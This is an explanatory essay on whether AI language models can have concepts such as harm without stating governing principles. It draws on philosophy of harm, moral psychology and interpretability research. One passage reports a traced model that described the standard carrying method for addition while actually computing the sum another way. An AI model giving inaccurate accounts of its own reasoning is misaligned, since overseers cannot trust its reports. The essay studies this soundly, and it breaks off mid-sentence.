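# Can learned AI systems possess concepts such as harm without being able to state the governing principles?

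## The question and the terms it needs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes concepts as the building blocks of thoughts. People rely on them to sort things, draw inferences, remember, learn and decide. Someone who has the concept of harm can think of a burn, a libel or a poisoned well as harmful, and can wonder whether something new is harmful. Philosophers use *concept possession* to mean the ability to think of things as falling under a concept. One long-standing disagreement about what this ability requires is whether a person must know a *governing principle*, a general statement that fixes which cases the concept applies to.

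That disagreement now extends to learned AI systems. A *language model* is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then, usually, to answer requests and follow norms such as avoiding harm. Nobody writes a definition of harm into its code, and probably nobody could. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'* (2026) described a ban on robots harming humans as nearly impossible to implement in traditional programming, because "harm" is ill-defined. Language models still sort harmful requests from harmless ones. It is an open question whether they do so by having the concept of harm, as a person can have it without being able to define it.

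### Having a concept, applying it and stating its principle

A nurse might judge cases of harm well without being able to define harm. She sees that a vaccination does not harm a child even though the child screams, and that a relative who secretly empties the child's savings account does harm the child, even if the child never finds out. Asked what all harmful acts have in common, she tries two definitions, thinks of an exception to each, and gives up. A student might answer immediately that an act harms someone when it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, which is a respectable definition, though philosophers dispute it. Yet he might misjudge the same cases, counting the vaccination as harmful because the child cried and the secret theft as harmless because nobody was upset.

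The nurse applies the concept of harm well but can't state a principle for it, whereas the student states a principle but applies the concept badly. His mistakes don't show that he lacks the concept altogether, because even a false belief about harm requires having the concept. People can also misapply a concept because they are missing facts. A cook who serves a mushroom that no one knows to be poisonous isn't mistaken about what harm is. The accounts differ, among other things, on how many mistakes someone can make and still possess the concept.

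The student's recitation is also not *articulation*, if that word means stating in words the rule one applies. He recites a sentence he has learned but applies some other rule, to do with tears and complaints.

A long tradition supports the student's view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* traces it to Socrates, who asked what all pious things share and tested each candidate definition by looking for counterexamples. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), the classical view holds that competent users of a concept know its definition, so grasping the concept of a bachelor means grasping "adult, unmarried male". But philosophers have produced few successful definitions, and bachelors are an unusually easy case. If competence required being able to state a definition, hardly anyone would be competent with harm, courage or knowledge.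 Either the nurse somehow knows a definition that she cannot state, or having the concept does not require knowing one.

### The standard of correctness and the operative rule

"Governing principle" can mean two things, and a good deal of confusion follows from running them together.

"Governing principle" can mean a statement of the *standard of correctness*, which is what makes an application of the concept right or wrong, whether or not anyone represents it. The student is wrong about the theft because of facts about the child and her money, and he would be wrong even if everybody agreed with him. The term can also mean the *operative rule*, which is the rule or mechanism that actually produces a thinker's verdicts. The student's operative rule is something close to "harmful if somebody shows distress".

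Distress is a *proxy* here, a feature that usually accompanies what a concept picks out and can replace it in a system's verdicts. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes a well-known machine learning example from work by Lapuschkin and colleagues. A vision model labelled pictures of horses correctly, but the researchers found that it did so by detecting a watermark. The horse pictures in the training and test sets came from the same collection and all carried the watermark, so the test did not reveal the problem. The model's operative rule was to look for the watermark, even though the standard of correctness for "horse" was still whether the picture showed a horse.

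In moral psychology, Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008), in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, distinguish expressed knowledge, which people can articulate, from operative knowledge, which guides what they do. English speakers reject "Him loves her" without hesitation, but few can explain why. Hauser and colleagues suggest that parts of morality work the same way. For AI systems, the term "operative rule" needs a broader meaning than "operative knowledge", because the rule may be only a mechanism, such as a watermark detector, that nobody would call knowledge.

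The phrase "cannot state the principle" is ambiguous. The nurse may be unable to say what makes acts harmful, a difficulty she shares with most moral philosophers. Or she may be unable to say how she arrives at her verdicts, which is an ordinary limit on self-knowledge. Progress on one problem need not help with the other. A researcher who found the exact mechanism behind a network's verdicts on harm would know the rule it operates by, but would still have to ask whether those verdicts were right.

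### Silence, false statements and idle statements

People fail to state principles in at least three ways. They may have nothing to say, say something false, or say something true that plays no part in producing their verdicts. The last of these can be called an *idle* statement.

Tacit knowledge became famous through cases of people who seem unable to explain what they know. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi began from the thought that "we can know more than we can tell", and the stock example is the chick-sexer, who quickly sorts day-old chicks into male and female. *Tacit knowledge second stab* (Thornton, 2020) reports that after four to six weeks of training, a newcomer might sort 200 chicks in 25 minutes with 95% accuracy. Thornton doubts the claim, implied by some writers, that even the experts cannot explain how they do it. Trainees often learned with the help of diagrams,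 which they outgrew once the skill became second nature, and they had to judge immediately because handling the chick altered the visual cue. An expert who offers no explanation now may therefore have had one earlier and stopped needing it.

When psychologists measure people's verdicts and then ask them to explain those verdicts, some of the explanations are false. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, gave people 32 short scenarios and had them rate the harmful act or omission in each on a seven-point scale from forbidden through permissible to obligatory. The scenarios came in pairs that differed in one factor. In one scenario, Evan drops a man in front of a runaway boxcar so that his body will slow it and save five others. In its partner, Dennis diverts the boxcar to save the five, but the lever he pulls also drops a man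 into its new path. Evan uses the man's death as a means, whereas Dennis foresees it as a side effect. People judged harm worse when it was a means, when it came from an action instead of an omission, and when it involved physical contact. The difference was statistically significant in 17 of the 18 pairs.

Cushman and colleagues showed participants their own pairs of answers and asked them to justify the difference. Participants named a factual difference that could account for their answers in 81% of justifications for action against omission, 60% for contact, and 32% for means against side effect. In justifications for the means and side-effect pairs, they offered a principle that did not fit their own answers in 16%, expressed uncertainty about how to justify the answers in 22%, denied any moral difference in 17%, and added facts not in the story or blamed a slip such as clicking the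 wrong button in 29%. A justification could fall into more than one category, and the coders agreed poorly on which principles failed to fit. The results suggest that the same population can state one of its regularities and not another. Because every scenario already contained a harm, however, the study bears on when people think harming is permissible, and only indirectly on how they tell what is harmful.

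The 81% figure also needs care, because Cushman and colleagues allow that people may have put together the principle about action only when asked for a reason. If so, the principle would be an idle statement, one that correctly describes their verdicts but did not produce them. Hauser and colleagues give a clearer example in the baseball fielder, who may know that a fly ball travels in a parabola and could even write down the quadratic. That knowledge doesn't get him to the right spot on the field, and he can't put into words what does.

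Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the standard method of carrying the 1. That method is correct, but the researchers found the model using a different one. Anthropic tentatively suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. The evidence comes from a single model, in a study published in March 2025, and the tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, so it is not enough to support a general law about how models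 describe their own reasoning.

Dictionaries, statutes and ethics papers are full of definitions of harm, so a network that has learned to predict such text can produce a good definition regardless of how it reaches its verdicts. Language models therefore rarely fail to state a principle, but the principle they state may be false or idle, meaning that it plays no part in producing the verdicts. False principles are easy to look for by comparing them with the verdicts. An idle principle can agree with every recorded verdict, in which case comparing outputs won't expose it. Even when a model's stated principle and its verdicts differ, its fluency is misleading. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) found that models which defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time often misapplied them. People who are "unable to state the principle" mostly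 lack the words, whereas a language model has the words but may decide cases in a way unconnected to them.

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. A principle stated in that reasoning becomes part of the input to everything the model writes afterward, so it can influence the answer. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does in a given case.

### How a language model acquires a norm

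Training starts with prediction. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which may be a word or only part of one. A training algorithm then adjusts the network to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Repeated over a vast body of text, these adjustments produce a system that can continue almost any text, including an ethics lecture or a poisoner's diary, but at this stage has no settled norm of its own.

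The training algorithm adjusts the network's *weights*, the numbers that determine how strongly each part of the network influences the next. The weights normally stay fixed after training. *Activations* are the numbers that the network computes at each layer from a particular input, and they change with every word. If a model has a norm against harm, its weights store that lasting disposition, and the model applies it to a particular request through its activations. As Budding explains, a neural network does not look up rules in a separate store while it processes an input, and individual weights do not generally correspond to individual rules.

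Developers instil norms in a further round of training, where they can use examples, ratings and written principles. The examples are sample answers, including refusals of dangerous requests, and training adjusts the weights to make similar answers more likely. For ratings, people or other models compare two answers and pick the better one, and training favours answers that resemble the winners. The best-known set of written principles is Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses it directly in training, including to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. The principles thus shape the weights at least partly through examples and rankings.

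None of these materials determines which rule the model will follow. A rater may judge as the nurse does, well but without a definition, and the patterns behind the rater's choices can shape a model even if nobody has ever stated them. But a cruder rule that agreed with the rater on the training cases would get the same ratings. Training on written principles starts from a statement, but that statement may not describe how the trained model behaves. The constitution's preface says that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document's ideals.

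The constitution also does not aim mainly at rule-following. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says that the previous version was a list of standalone principles, and that Anthropic now wants models to apply broad principles in new situations instead of following specific rules mechanically. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) grant that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but they generally prefer good judgment because rules often fail to anticipate every situation. They also hope that Claude will understand its circumstances well enough to construct for itself any rules they might have written. Doing so would require the nurse's judgment and also the ability to articulate rules, which she lacks.

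### Two questions

Does possessing a concept require a tacitly known principle? *Tacit knowledge* is information that causally guides verdicts even if the person or system that has it cannot state it. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke holds that some concepts rest on *implicit conceptions*, tacitly known principles that explain how a thinker uses and understands them. *The Implicit Conception of Implicit Conceptions*, a reply to him, says these conceptions are meant to explain uses of a concept that are rational but not straightforwardly inferential. The nurse's verdicts seem to be of this kind. If Peacocke's account fits harm, she knows the principle and lacks only access to it, and a model that has the concept should contain something comparable. Otherwise, there may be no principle for her to access, and failing to find one inside a network would not be evidence that the network lacks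 the concept.

Applying a concept consistently does not amount to grasping it. *Grasp* means possessing a concept well enough to be guided by its standard of correctness, rather than by a stand-in, when judging cases. The student is perfectly consistent, but he is tracking distress. If he had only ever judged burns and beatings, he would have been right every time, and no one would have guessed what he was tracking. His record would have shown *mere conformity*, which is behaviour that fits a rule without being guided by it.

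Answering one of these questions does not answer the other. Someone may hold that possessing a concept requires no principle at all and still deny that a consistent record is enough for grasp. And a network's verdicts on harm might all be guided by tacit information that is definite but mistaken, such as that harm is whatever makes people cry.

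## Harm as a concept people apply without an agreed definition

The definition of harm that the student recited is a serious philosophical theory called the *counterfactual comparative account*, which holds that an event harms someone if and only if she would have been better off had it not occurred. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe it as the most widely accepted definition. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, think that it and its main competitor are both probably false.

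### A difference in well-being

The account amounts to a subtraction. Write W(e) for the well-being a person has over her whole life given that event e occurs, and W(not-e) for the well-being she would have had without it. Then:

harm of e = W(not-e) − W(e)

A positive result means that the event harmed the person, and a negative one that it benefited her. On a made-up scale from 0 to 100, the life of the child whose relative secretly empties her savings account might come to 74, when it would have come to 80 with the money. The theft then harms her by 80 − 74 = 6, even if she never hears of it. Another child's life might come to 80 with a vaccination, when without it she would have caught measles and ended at 65. Her result is 65 − 80 = −15, so the vaccination benefits her even after counting the distress that made her scream. The student's definition gives the right answer in both of the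 cases he got wrong.

The counterfactual account of harm compares how well off someone is with how well off they would otherwise have been, which can differ from how well off they were before. Johansson and Risberg describe a boy recovering from a long illness, whose mother wants him to stay ill and gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms chronic. He ends up exactly as well off as he was before the drug, so a before-and-after comparison shows no harm. The counterfactual account counts the drug as harmful because he would have recovered fully without it. It also explains how a painless killing harms the victim, who loses the good years he would have had.

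### Three hard cases

Suppose we measure harm by subtracting the value of a person's life as it went from the value it would have had without the act. An assassin shoots a man dead, but a second assassin would have killed him a moment later. If the man's life has a value of 40 either way, the difference is 40 − 40 = 0, so by this measure the first assassin did him no harm. Philosophers call this *preemption*, because one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect.

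Measuring harm by comparing how well off someone is with how well off they would otherwise have been can even give the wrong sign. In a case that Johansson and Risberg discuss, the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. If he hadn't, he would have sprayed both, although he could also have left Batman alone. If Batman's well-being is 50 with no gas, 45 with one eye sprayed and 40 with two, the harm is 40 − 45 = −5, which makes the attack a benefit.

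Preemption makes the account miss harms, but the account can also find harms where there seem to be none. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then keeps them. If Robin's life has a value of 70 without the clubs and would have had a value of 71 with them, the account implies that Batman has harmed him by 1. Bradley finds that implausible, since Batman has merely failed to benefit Robin. Hanna (2016), in *Harm*, defends the account against this objection. Johansson and Risberg list Hanna among those who think that Batman's decision does harm Robin, but they suggest suspending judgment.

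Their own variation is harder to accept. Batman owns an excellent set of golf clubs and a slightly worse one, and gives Robin the worse set. If he had not, he would have given Robin the better set, and Robin would have been better off. The account therefore implies that a generous present harmed Robin. A rule that omissions never harm anyone would not avoid this result, since giving a present is an action. The rule would also imply that a nurse who withholds a patient's insulin does not harm the patient.

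The third difficulty, the *non-identity problem*, comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit and concerns acts that determine who exists. Johansson and Risberg imagine that Betty can create a boy or abstain. If she creates him, his life will be good overall, but he will probably get a lethal disease at the age of ten. She creates him, and he dies of the disease. If she had abstained, perhaps he would have had no level of well-being, because he would not have existed, or perhaps his level would have been zero. If his short life comes to 12, subtracting that from what he would have had otherwise gives either an undefined result or 0 − 12 = −12, and on neither reading did Betty harm him. Some philosophers accept this conclusion, while others think she did harm him, since her act led to his disease as well as his life.

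Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, counts these three among five serious objections but still defends the account, partly by arguing that counterfactuals depend on context. "If the Joker had not sprayed one eye" can direct attention to his spraying both eyes or to his leaving Batman alone, and whether he harmed Batman depends on which. Johansson and Risberg object that harm is supposed to give people reasons for action. The Joker can't spray relative to one context and refrain relative to another, so it is hard to see how he could follow a rule against harming if what counts as harm varied with context. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, tries to repair the account differently. He thinks it goes wrong by judging every act by the same criterion, when only some of the alternatives are directly relevant to the question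 that a situation raises.

### Causes, bad states and doing without harm

The main rival is the *causal account*, on which an event harms someone by causing her to be in a bad state. Its defenders disagree about what makes a state bad. On the *non-comparative* version, the state is bad in itself, whatever the alternative would have been. Richens and colleagues quote the philosopher Elizabeth Harman's version, which lists pain, mental or physical discomfort, illness, deformity, disability and death as harmful to cause in another person.

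That list handles the hard cases well. The first assassin caused a death, regardless of what the second would have done. The list includes the boy's disease but not a lack of golf clubs. But as quoted, it gives only a sufficient condition, so it doesn't strictly rule out that Batman harmed Robin. It also misses some harms. Richens and colleagues point out that someone who steals half of a lottery jackpot has arguably harmed the winner, who is still rich and not in a bad state. Painless killing is also a problem if "bad" means intrinsically bad, because many philosophers deny that being dead is bad in itself. Harman's list avoids this problem by naming death, but it doesn't explain what death and a headache have in common that makes both of them harms.

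Gardner (2014) agrees that the non-comparative account is inadequate, but denies that this defeats every attempt to explain the non-identity problem in terms of harm. Johansson and Risberg place her with those who combine the two approaches. In its simplest form, the combined view is that an event harms someone if it causes her to be in a state that she would have been better off not being in. Johansson and Risberg object with a case in which a hundred people queue to help Batman, each holding a pill that would cure him. Any of the first ninety-nine pills would raise him to the same fairly high level of well-being, and the last, which tastes of strawberries, would raise him slightly higher. The first person in the queue cures him. Johansson and Risberg argue that if Batman had not been at that fairly high level, it would have been because he got the strawberry pill, and he would have been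 better off. The combined view therefore implies that the person who cured him harmed him. A defender can dispute the claim about what would have happened, and Johansson and Risberg admit that a stricter theory of counterfactuals would block it.

Other philosophers have stopped looking for a single comparison. Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, holds that some harms consist in a loss of well-being and others in the presence of ill-being. Johansson and Risberg propose that to harm someone is to affect her well-being adversely. This fits nearly every case, because wherever people are unsure whether an act harms someone, they are about equally unsure whether it affects her adversely. It fits so well partly because it is so unspecific, since Johansson and Risberg offer no analysis of "adversely affecting". They rely on readers understanding that notion well enough to see that neither counterfactuals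 nor causation captures it. They may be right, but then their analysis still leaves the nurse with a phrase she can apply but not define.

Bradley's *Doing Away with Harm* (2012) draws a more drastic conclusion, that better-behaved notions should replace harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes his description of harm as "a Frankensteinian jumble", and Johansson and Risberg quote his hope that it will "go the way of phlogiston", the substance that chemists once believed burning things released. If Bradley is right, verdicts about harm may come from several notions that share a word, and no single governing principle exists for anyone to know. But the failure of the published definitions is weak evidence for this, because philosophers have also struggled to define knowledge and few propose to do without it.

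Bradley asks that an analysis of harm "fit the data", and the data are people's judgements about cases. A philosopher proposes a definition, works out what it implies about the assassin or the golf clubs, and rejects it if people judge the case differently. Cases can test a definition this way only if people can often recognise harm without it. But competent people disagree about some cases, such as the withheld clubs and the boy who dies at ten, even though nobody seems to have missed a fact. The standard of correctness may itself be unsettled in those cases.

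### Formal definitions

Two groups of researchers have tried to define harm precisely enough for automated decisions. Beckers and colleagues say this is needed because autonomous systems, unlike human agents, have no informal understanding of harm to guide their actions. They were writing in 2022 about machines such as self-driving cars, and their remark does not obviously apply to language models.

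Richens and colleagues keep the counterfactual comparison but let the user choose the *default action* to compare with. Harm is the well-being that a person would have gained if the agent had taken that action instead. Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so an algorithm that uses only survival rates can't distinguish the two treatments.

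With "no treatment" as the default action, the harm of a treatment is the probability that a patient dies with it but would have lived without it. This is zero for treatment 1 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for treatment 2, because half of the people treatment 2 kills would have recovered on their own. The benefit is the probability that a patient lives with the treatment but would have died without it, which is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for treatment 2. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, which equals the gain in survival over no treatment. A system that gives harm extra weight will prefer treatment 1, as doctors do.

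Comparing an action with the default also resolves the gift example. Someone with no obligation to give golf clubs keeps them by default, so keeping them does no harm. For a shop assistant whose customer has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, so keeping them harms the customer.

Cases of preemption require a further distinction. Suppose that Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have. Richens and colleagues measure the *direct* harm of Alice's action by ignoring its effect on Eve. They imagine that Alice doesn't rob Bob and Eve still holds back, as she in fact did, so Bob keeps his property. They also describe a case in which Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. This shooting has the same causal structure as a robbery that prevents a worse robbery, so the causal model doesn't settle which measure to use. The researchers count the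 direct harm in the robbery and the total effect in the shooting because those measures match people's intuitions.

Beckers and colleagues use a default level of well-being in place of a default action. An event harms someone, on their definition, if two conditions hold:

1. She ends up below the default level.
2. The event, rather than some alternative to it, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

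Beckers and colleagues take their notion of causation from Halpern's earlier work. It allows some facts to be held as they actually were when asking what would have happened without an event. In a model of the assassins case, the victim dies if either bullet hits him, and the second bullet hits him only if the first does not. Without the first shot, the second bullet would kill him. But if we also hold fixed the fact that the second bullet never hit him, he lives. The first shot therefore caused his death, and if the default is being alive, it harmed him. Beckers and colleagues work this out for an example of Bradley's, in which a heart attack kills Batman a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body.

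One account sets the default at how well off Robin is without the golf clubs, so Batman does not harm him by not giving him a set. If Robin were Batman's long-serving caddy and had received a new set every season, the default would be higher and Batman would have harmed him. A customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

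Beckers and colleagues and Richens and colleagues each offer a counterexample to the other's definition of harm. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes the standard drug to a patient with a very rare and severe allergy to it. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did that and so caused no harm, which seems wrong. Richens and colleagues reply that "no treatment" is the better default there. In their own example, an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. A second sharpshooter would have killed him if the officer had tried. If we hold fixed that the second sharpshooter never fired, the officer's inaction becomes a cause of the death, and the definition of Beckers and colleagues implies that the officer harmed a man he could not have saved.

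Neither definition alone settles the non-identity problem. Both compare one person's levels of well-being, so anyone applying them to the problem must first decide what level, if any, to assign to never having existed.

Both groups regard the freedom to choose a default as an advantage, and it does show where some disagreements lie. Two people who dispute whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain may agree about every causal fact and differ over the default. But neither group gives a general procedure for choosing one. Beckers and colleagues appeal to what Robin is entitled to expect, and Richens and colleagues to what Alice has an obligation to do. These are ethical judgments, much like the verdicts the definition was supposed to deliver. A system using either formula would still depend on someone like the nurse to choose the default.

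### What ordinary people can state

Most of the psychological evidence comes from people's judgments about whether causing harm is permissible. In the study by Cushman and colleagues, people could usually explain their judgments about harm caused by action versus omission, but rarely their judgments about harm caused as a means versus as a side effect.

The sample was 332 visitors to a public website, a quarter of whom had some formal teaching in moral philosophy. Each person justified up to five pairs of their own answers, and only pairs that had followed the pattern. The percentages are therefore shares of 526 justifications, and the study does not report how many people could state each principle. The standard was lenient because a justification could pass without naming the factor under study, but 95% of those that passed did name it.

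The wording of the stories is unlikely to explain the gap, because Evan's story appears in three comparisons. It is paired with Dennis's story, with one in which Jeff lets the man fall (the omission comparison), and with one in which Frank pushes the man by hand (the contact comparison). People could often say what separated Evan from Jeff but seldom what separated him from Dennis. The gap remained when Cushman and colleagues controlled for how differently people had rated the two stories in each pair.

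The differences in ratings were small, averaging half a point or less on the seven-point scale in five of the six pairs that compared means with side effects. An average difference of that size shows a tendency in a population, but not how many individuals shared it. Cushman and colleagues also use "principle" to mean only a single factor that consistently shifts judgments, and they make no assumption about the psychological mechanism.

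Cushman and colleagues' results for physical contact are odder, because people could often name contact as what made their two answers differ, but some then rejected it as a valid reason. One participant admitted being fooled because pulling a line had seemed more passive than pushing a man. The researchers suspect that people identified the factor by looking at their own answers, then decided on reflection that it was morally irrelevant. If so, the rule people applied included a factor they would not accept as part of the standard of correctness.

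In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) examined the contrast between means and side effects in a large web study. Reviewing this line of research, Cushman and Greene (2011) conclude that people at least sometimes judge in line with prominent philosophical or legal principles that they are not explicitly aware of. They add that some of these patterns appear by early childhood, long before anyone could have taught the child the principles.

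### Moral dumbfounding

Better-known research appears to show people keeping a moral judgment without having any reasons for it. In an unpublished study from 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues told participants about Julie and Mark, college-age siblings who have sex once, in private, using two forms of contraception. They enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer then challenged participants' reasons for disapproving, usually by pointing out that no harm was done. The share who thought the act was acceptable rose from 20% to 32% during the interview. Many of the rest reportedly said that they could not explain their judgment but just knew the act was wrong. Haidt's group called this *moral dumbfounding*.

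Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that participants had a good reason, namely that they did not believe the story. The researchers asked 24 students to rate the believability of its claims from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep the secret, about 25 for the claim that their relationship would not suffer, and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them. Every student rated at least one claim at 40 or below.

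They then repeated the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved. Participants chose reasons from a list, heard that no harm had occurred or would occur, and chose again. Nobody changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons chosen fell from about two to 0.3, and 15 of the 21 endorsed the statement that they had no strong reason and just felt that the act was wrong. By the usual criteria these people were dumbfounded. Yet all 21 said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. Seventeen had dropped reasons despite this disbelief, and when the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, all 17 agreed that they should not have dropped them. Most explained that they had felt pressed to do so, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

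In a third study, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students three times over about six weeks, so that the students gave their verdicts and reported their beliefs about harm on separate occasions. After accounting for those beliefs and the students' other moral standards, the researchers estimated the rate of dumbfounding at about zero.

All three studies used small classes of students, and some people may have ticked "I don't have a strong reason" because it was printed as an option. However, *Moral Dumbfounding*, an online guide to this research, cites a finding by Haidt and a colleague that distracting people with another task made them more dumbfounded without changing their judgments, and notes further support for such an effect from 2023. Distracted people may lose access to their reasons more easily than to their judgments, but they may also find it harder to stand up to an interviewer.

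Royzman and colleagues have at least shown that people who fall silent under questioning may still have reasons, which in this case were largely about harm. Participants who were told repeatedly that an act was harmless still thought of it as harmful but stopped saying so. This challenge applies less to the results on means and side effects, because those participants wrote their explanations on a website, with no interviewer to contradict them. Cushman and colleagues also point out that a single verdict about Julie and Mark requires no principle beyond "sex between siblings is wrong", which anyone can state. A consistent difference across many pairs of stories requires a more general principle, which people struggled to find.

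### What a demand for the principle would imply

If having the concept of harm required being able to state the correct principle, most people would lack it, because they have never attempted a definition. Some philosophers who specialize in harm would lack it too. Bradley and Gardner have published on harm for years, but they reject the counterfactual account, so they would not have the concept if that account is correct. The same would be true of Hanna and Klocksiem if a causal account is correct. If every published account is wrong, it is hard to name anyone who would have the concept, and the philosophers who argue over the golf clubs would not even be disagreeing about the same thing. A weaker requirement, that people be able to state the rule they themselves apply, would exclude fewer people, but the results on means and side effects suggest that it would still exclude many.

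That is a good reason to reject the demand, but it doesn't show that people judge without a principle. The distinction between means and side effects changed the verdicts of people who could not name it, so a factor can guide people's judgment even when they can't report it. Counterexamples refute only the definitions that people have written down, and the nurse may still rely on an unwritten one. Some philosophers infer that people who use a concept know its principle tacitly, while others infer that concepts like harm have no principle that can be stated. Either view would explain why the nurse failed to produce a definition.

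## What it takes to have a concept: the main accounts

Whether the nurse and the student have the concept of harm depends on which account of concepts is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers identify concepts with mental representations, others with abilities, and others with abstract objects such as the meanings of words. Nearly all the accounts below are compatible with the nurse having the concept. They differ on whether the student has it, because he recites a good definition but decides cases by looking for distress. A language model might turn out to be like him.

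### Definitions

On the classical view, a concept consists of simpler concepts that together give a definition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the definition's conditions must be individually necessary and jointly sufficient in every possible case, not only in actual ones. A hypothetical case involving a second assassin can therefore refute a definition of harm that classifies every real murder correctly.

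If the counterfactual comparative account were the right definition, having the concept of harm would mean having the concepts of an event, of well-being and of what would otherwise have happened, and combining them correctly. Part of the view's appeal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the same components explain how a person learns the concept (by assembling them), how they classify a case (by checking each one) and what the concept refers to (whatever satisfies them all). The nurse could do this checking without noticing, so the view requires a tacit principle but not the ability to state it. A network would have the concept if it represented the components and reached its verdicts by combining them, but not if it reached the same verdicts some other way.

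Besides lacking successful definitions, the view has trouble explaining findings from psychology. People judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums, and they classify apples as fruit more quickly. A definition doesn't explain this, since both fruits satisfy it equally well. Some theorists keep only the necessary conditions, so that killing, for example, must involve causing a death. A necessary condition on harm might be that the victim can fare well or badly. That rules out harming a stone, but it doesn't distinguish the vaccination from the theft.

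### Prototypes, examples and theories

On the prototype view, something falls under a concept if it has enough of the features the concept encodes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone's prototype of harm gives 3 points each for pain and injury, 2 each for lost property and protest, and 1 for secrecy, and that 5 points are enough. A beating that causes pain, injury and protest scores 8. The secret theft of the child's savings scores only 2 + 1 = 3, so it doesn't count as harm. The vaccination does count, because it scores 3 for pain and 2 for protest, since the child screams. These are the student's two mistakes. Other weights would correct them but might introduce new ones.

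On exemplar views, a person remembers particular harms and classifies a new case by its similarity to them, without using a summary or any other general statement. The nurse might be relying on patients she has known. It is less clear whether a prototype counts as a principle. A weighted list with a threshold determines which cases the concept applies to, so it is a tacit principle in a thin sense, but few people would find it illuminating if someone wrote it down.

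Both views suit neural networks, which learn from examples. But similarity is a poor guide to what people say when they stop to think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon. Most people, including children, say that it is still a dog. Likewise, an amputation that saves a patient's life may look more like an assault than like most treatments, but the nurse would still recognize it as treatment.

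Theory theorists explain such judgments by treating a concept as something like a term in a scientific theory. The nurse would have a tacit theory of what makes lives go better or worse, and the concept of harm would get its content from its place in that theory. But people's theories differ. If the content of a concept depends on the whole theory around it, Hanna and Bradley may not share a concept of harm, in which case they cannot disagree about it.

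### Fodor's locked symbols

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that a concept is a mental symbol, and that what it is about depends on its connection to a property in the world, not on its internal structure. On his view, having the concept of harm means having a symbol with the right kind of lawful connection to the property of being harmful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places this approach in a tradition that goes back to Saul Kripke's work on names. Someone whose only belief about Gödel is that he discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic is still thinking about Gödel, even if someone else really made the discovery. In the same way, a person with a false theory of harm may still be thinking about harm.

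Other things besides harm can trigger the symbol, including tears, so Fodor had to explain why it doesn't just mean "harm or tears". He answered that tears trigger the symbol only because harm does, so breaking the link with harm would also break the link with tears, but not the reverse. The vision model that found horses by their watermark fails this test. Horses triggered its "horse" response only through the watermark, so the response was locked to watermarks. The student may also fail if he responds to harm only through distress.

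On Fodor's account, a person can have the concept of harm without being able to state a principle or even holding one tacitly. A tacit rule might help to keep the person's mental symbol locked to harm, but so might a habit, an instrument or a well-informed friend.

Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines whether language models meet conditions of this kind, including Fodor's requirement that a representation have causal powers. One of its examples is Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without describing the rules or the board. The researchers then trained separate classifiers, called *probes*, to identify from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes had an error rate of only 1.7%. Since a probe might pick up information that the model never uses, the researchers also altered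 the activations, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

So a network's internal states can carry information about something its input never describes, and that information can drive its output. This is still far from having a symbol for harm. Researchers can check a supposed harm symbol only against somebody's judgments of harm, whereas anyone can check whether a square is black. If harm is the jumble that Bradley takes it to be, there may be no single property for a symbol to lock onto.

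### Peacocke's possession conditions

In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), Christopher Peacocke identified each concept by what a thinker must do to possess it. Ludwig (1994), in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind*, a critical review of the book, sets out the general form: F is the unique concept C such that a thinker possesses C only by meeting a certain condition. The clearest example is the concept that people express with "and". A thinker possesses it if there is exactly one concept C for which she finds these inferences compelling:

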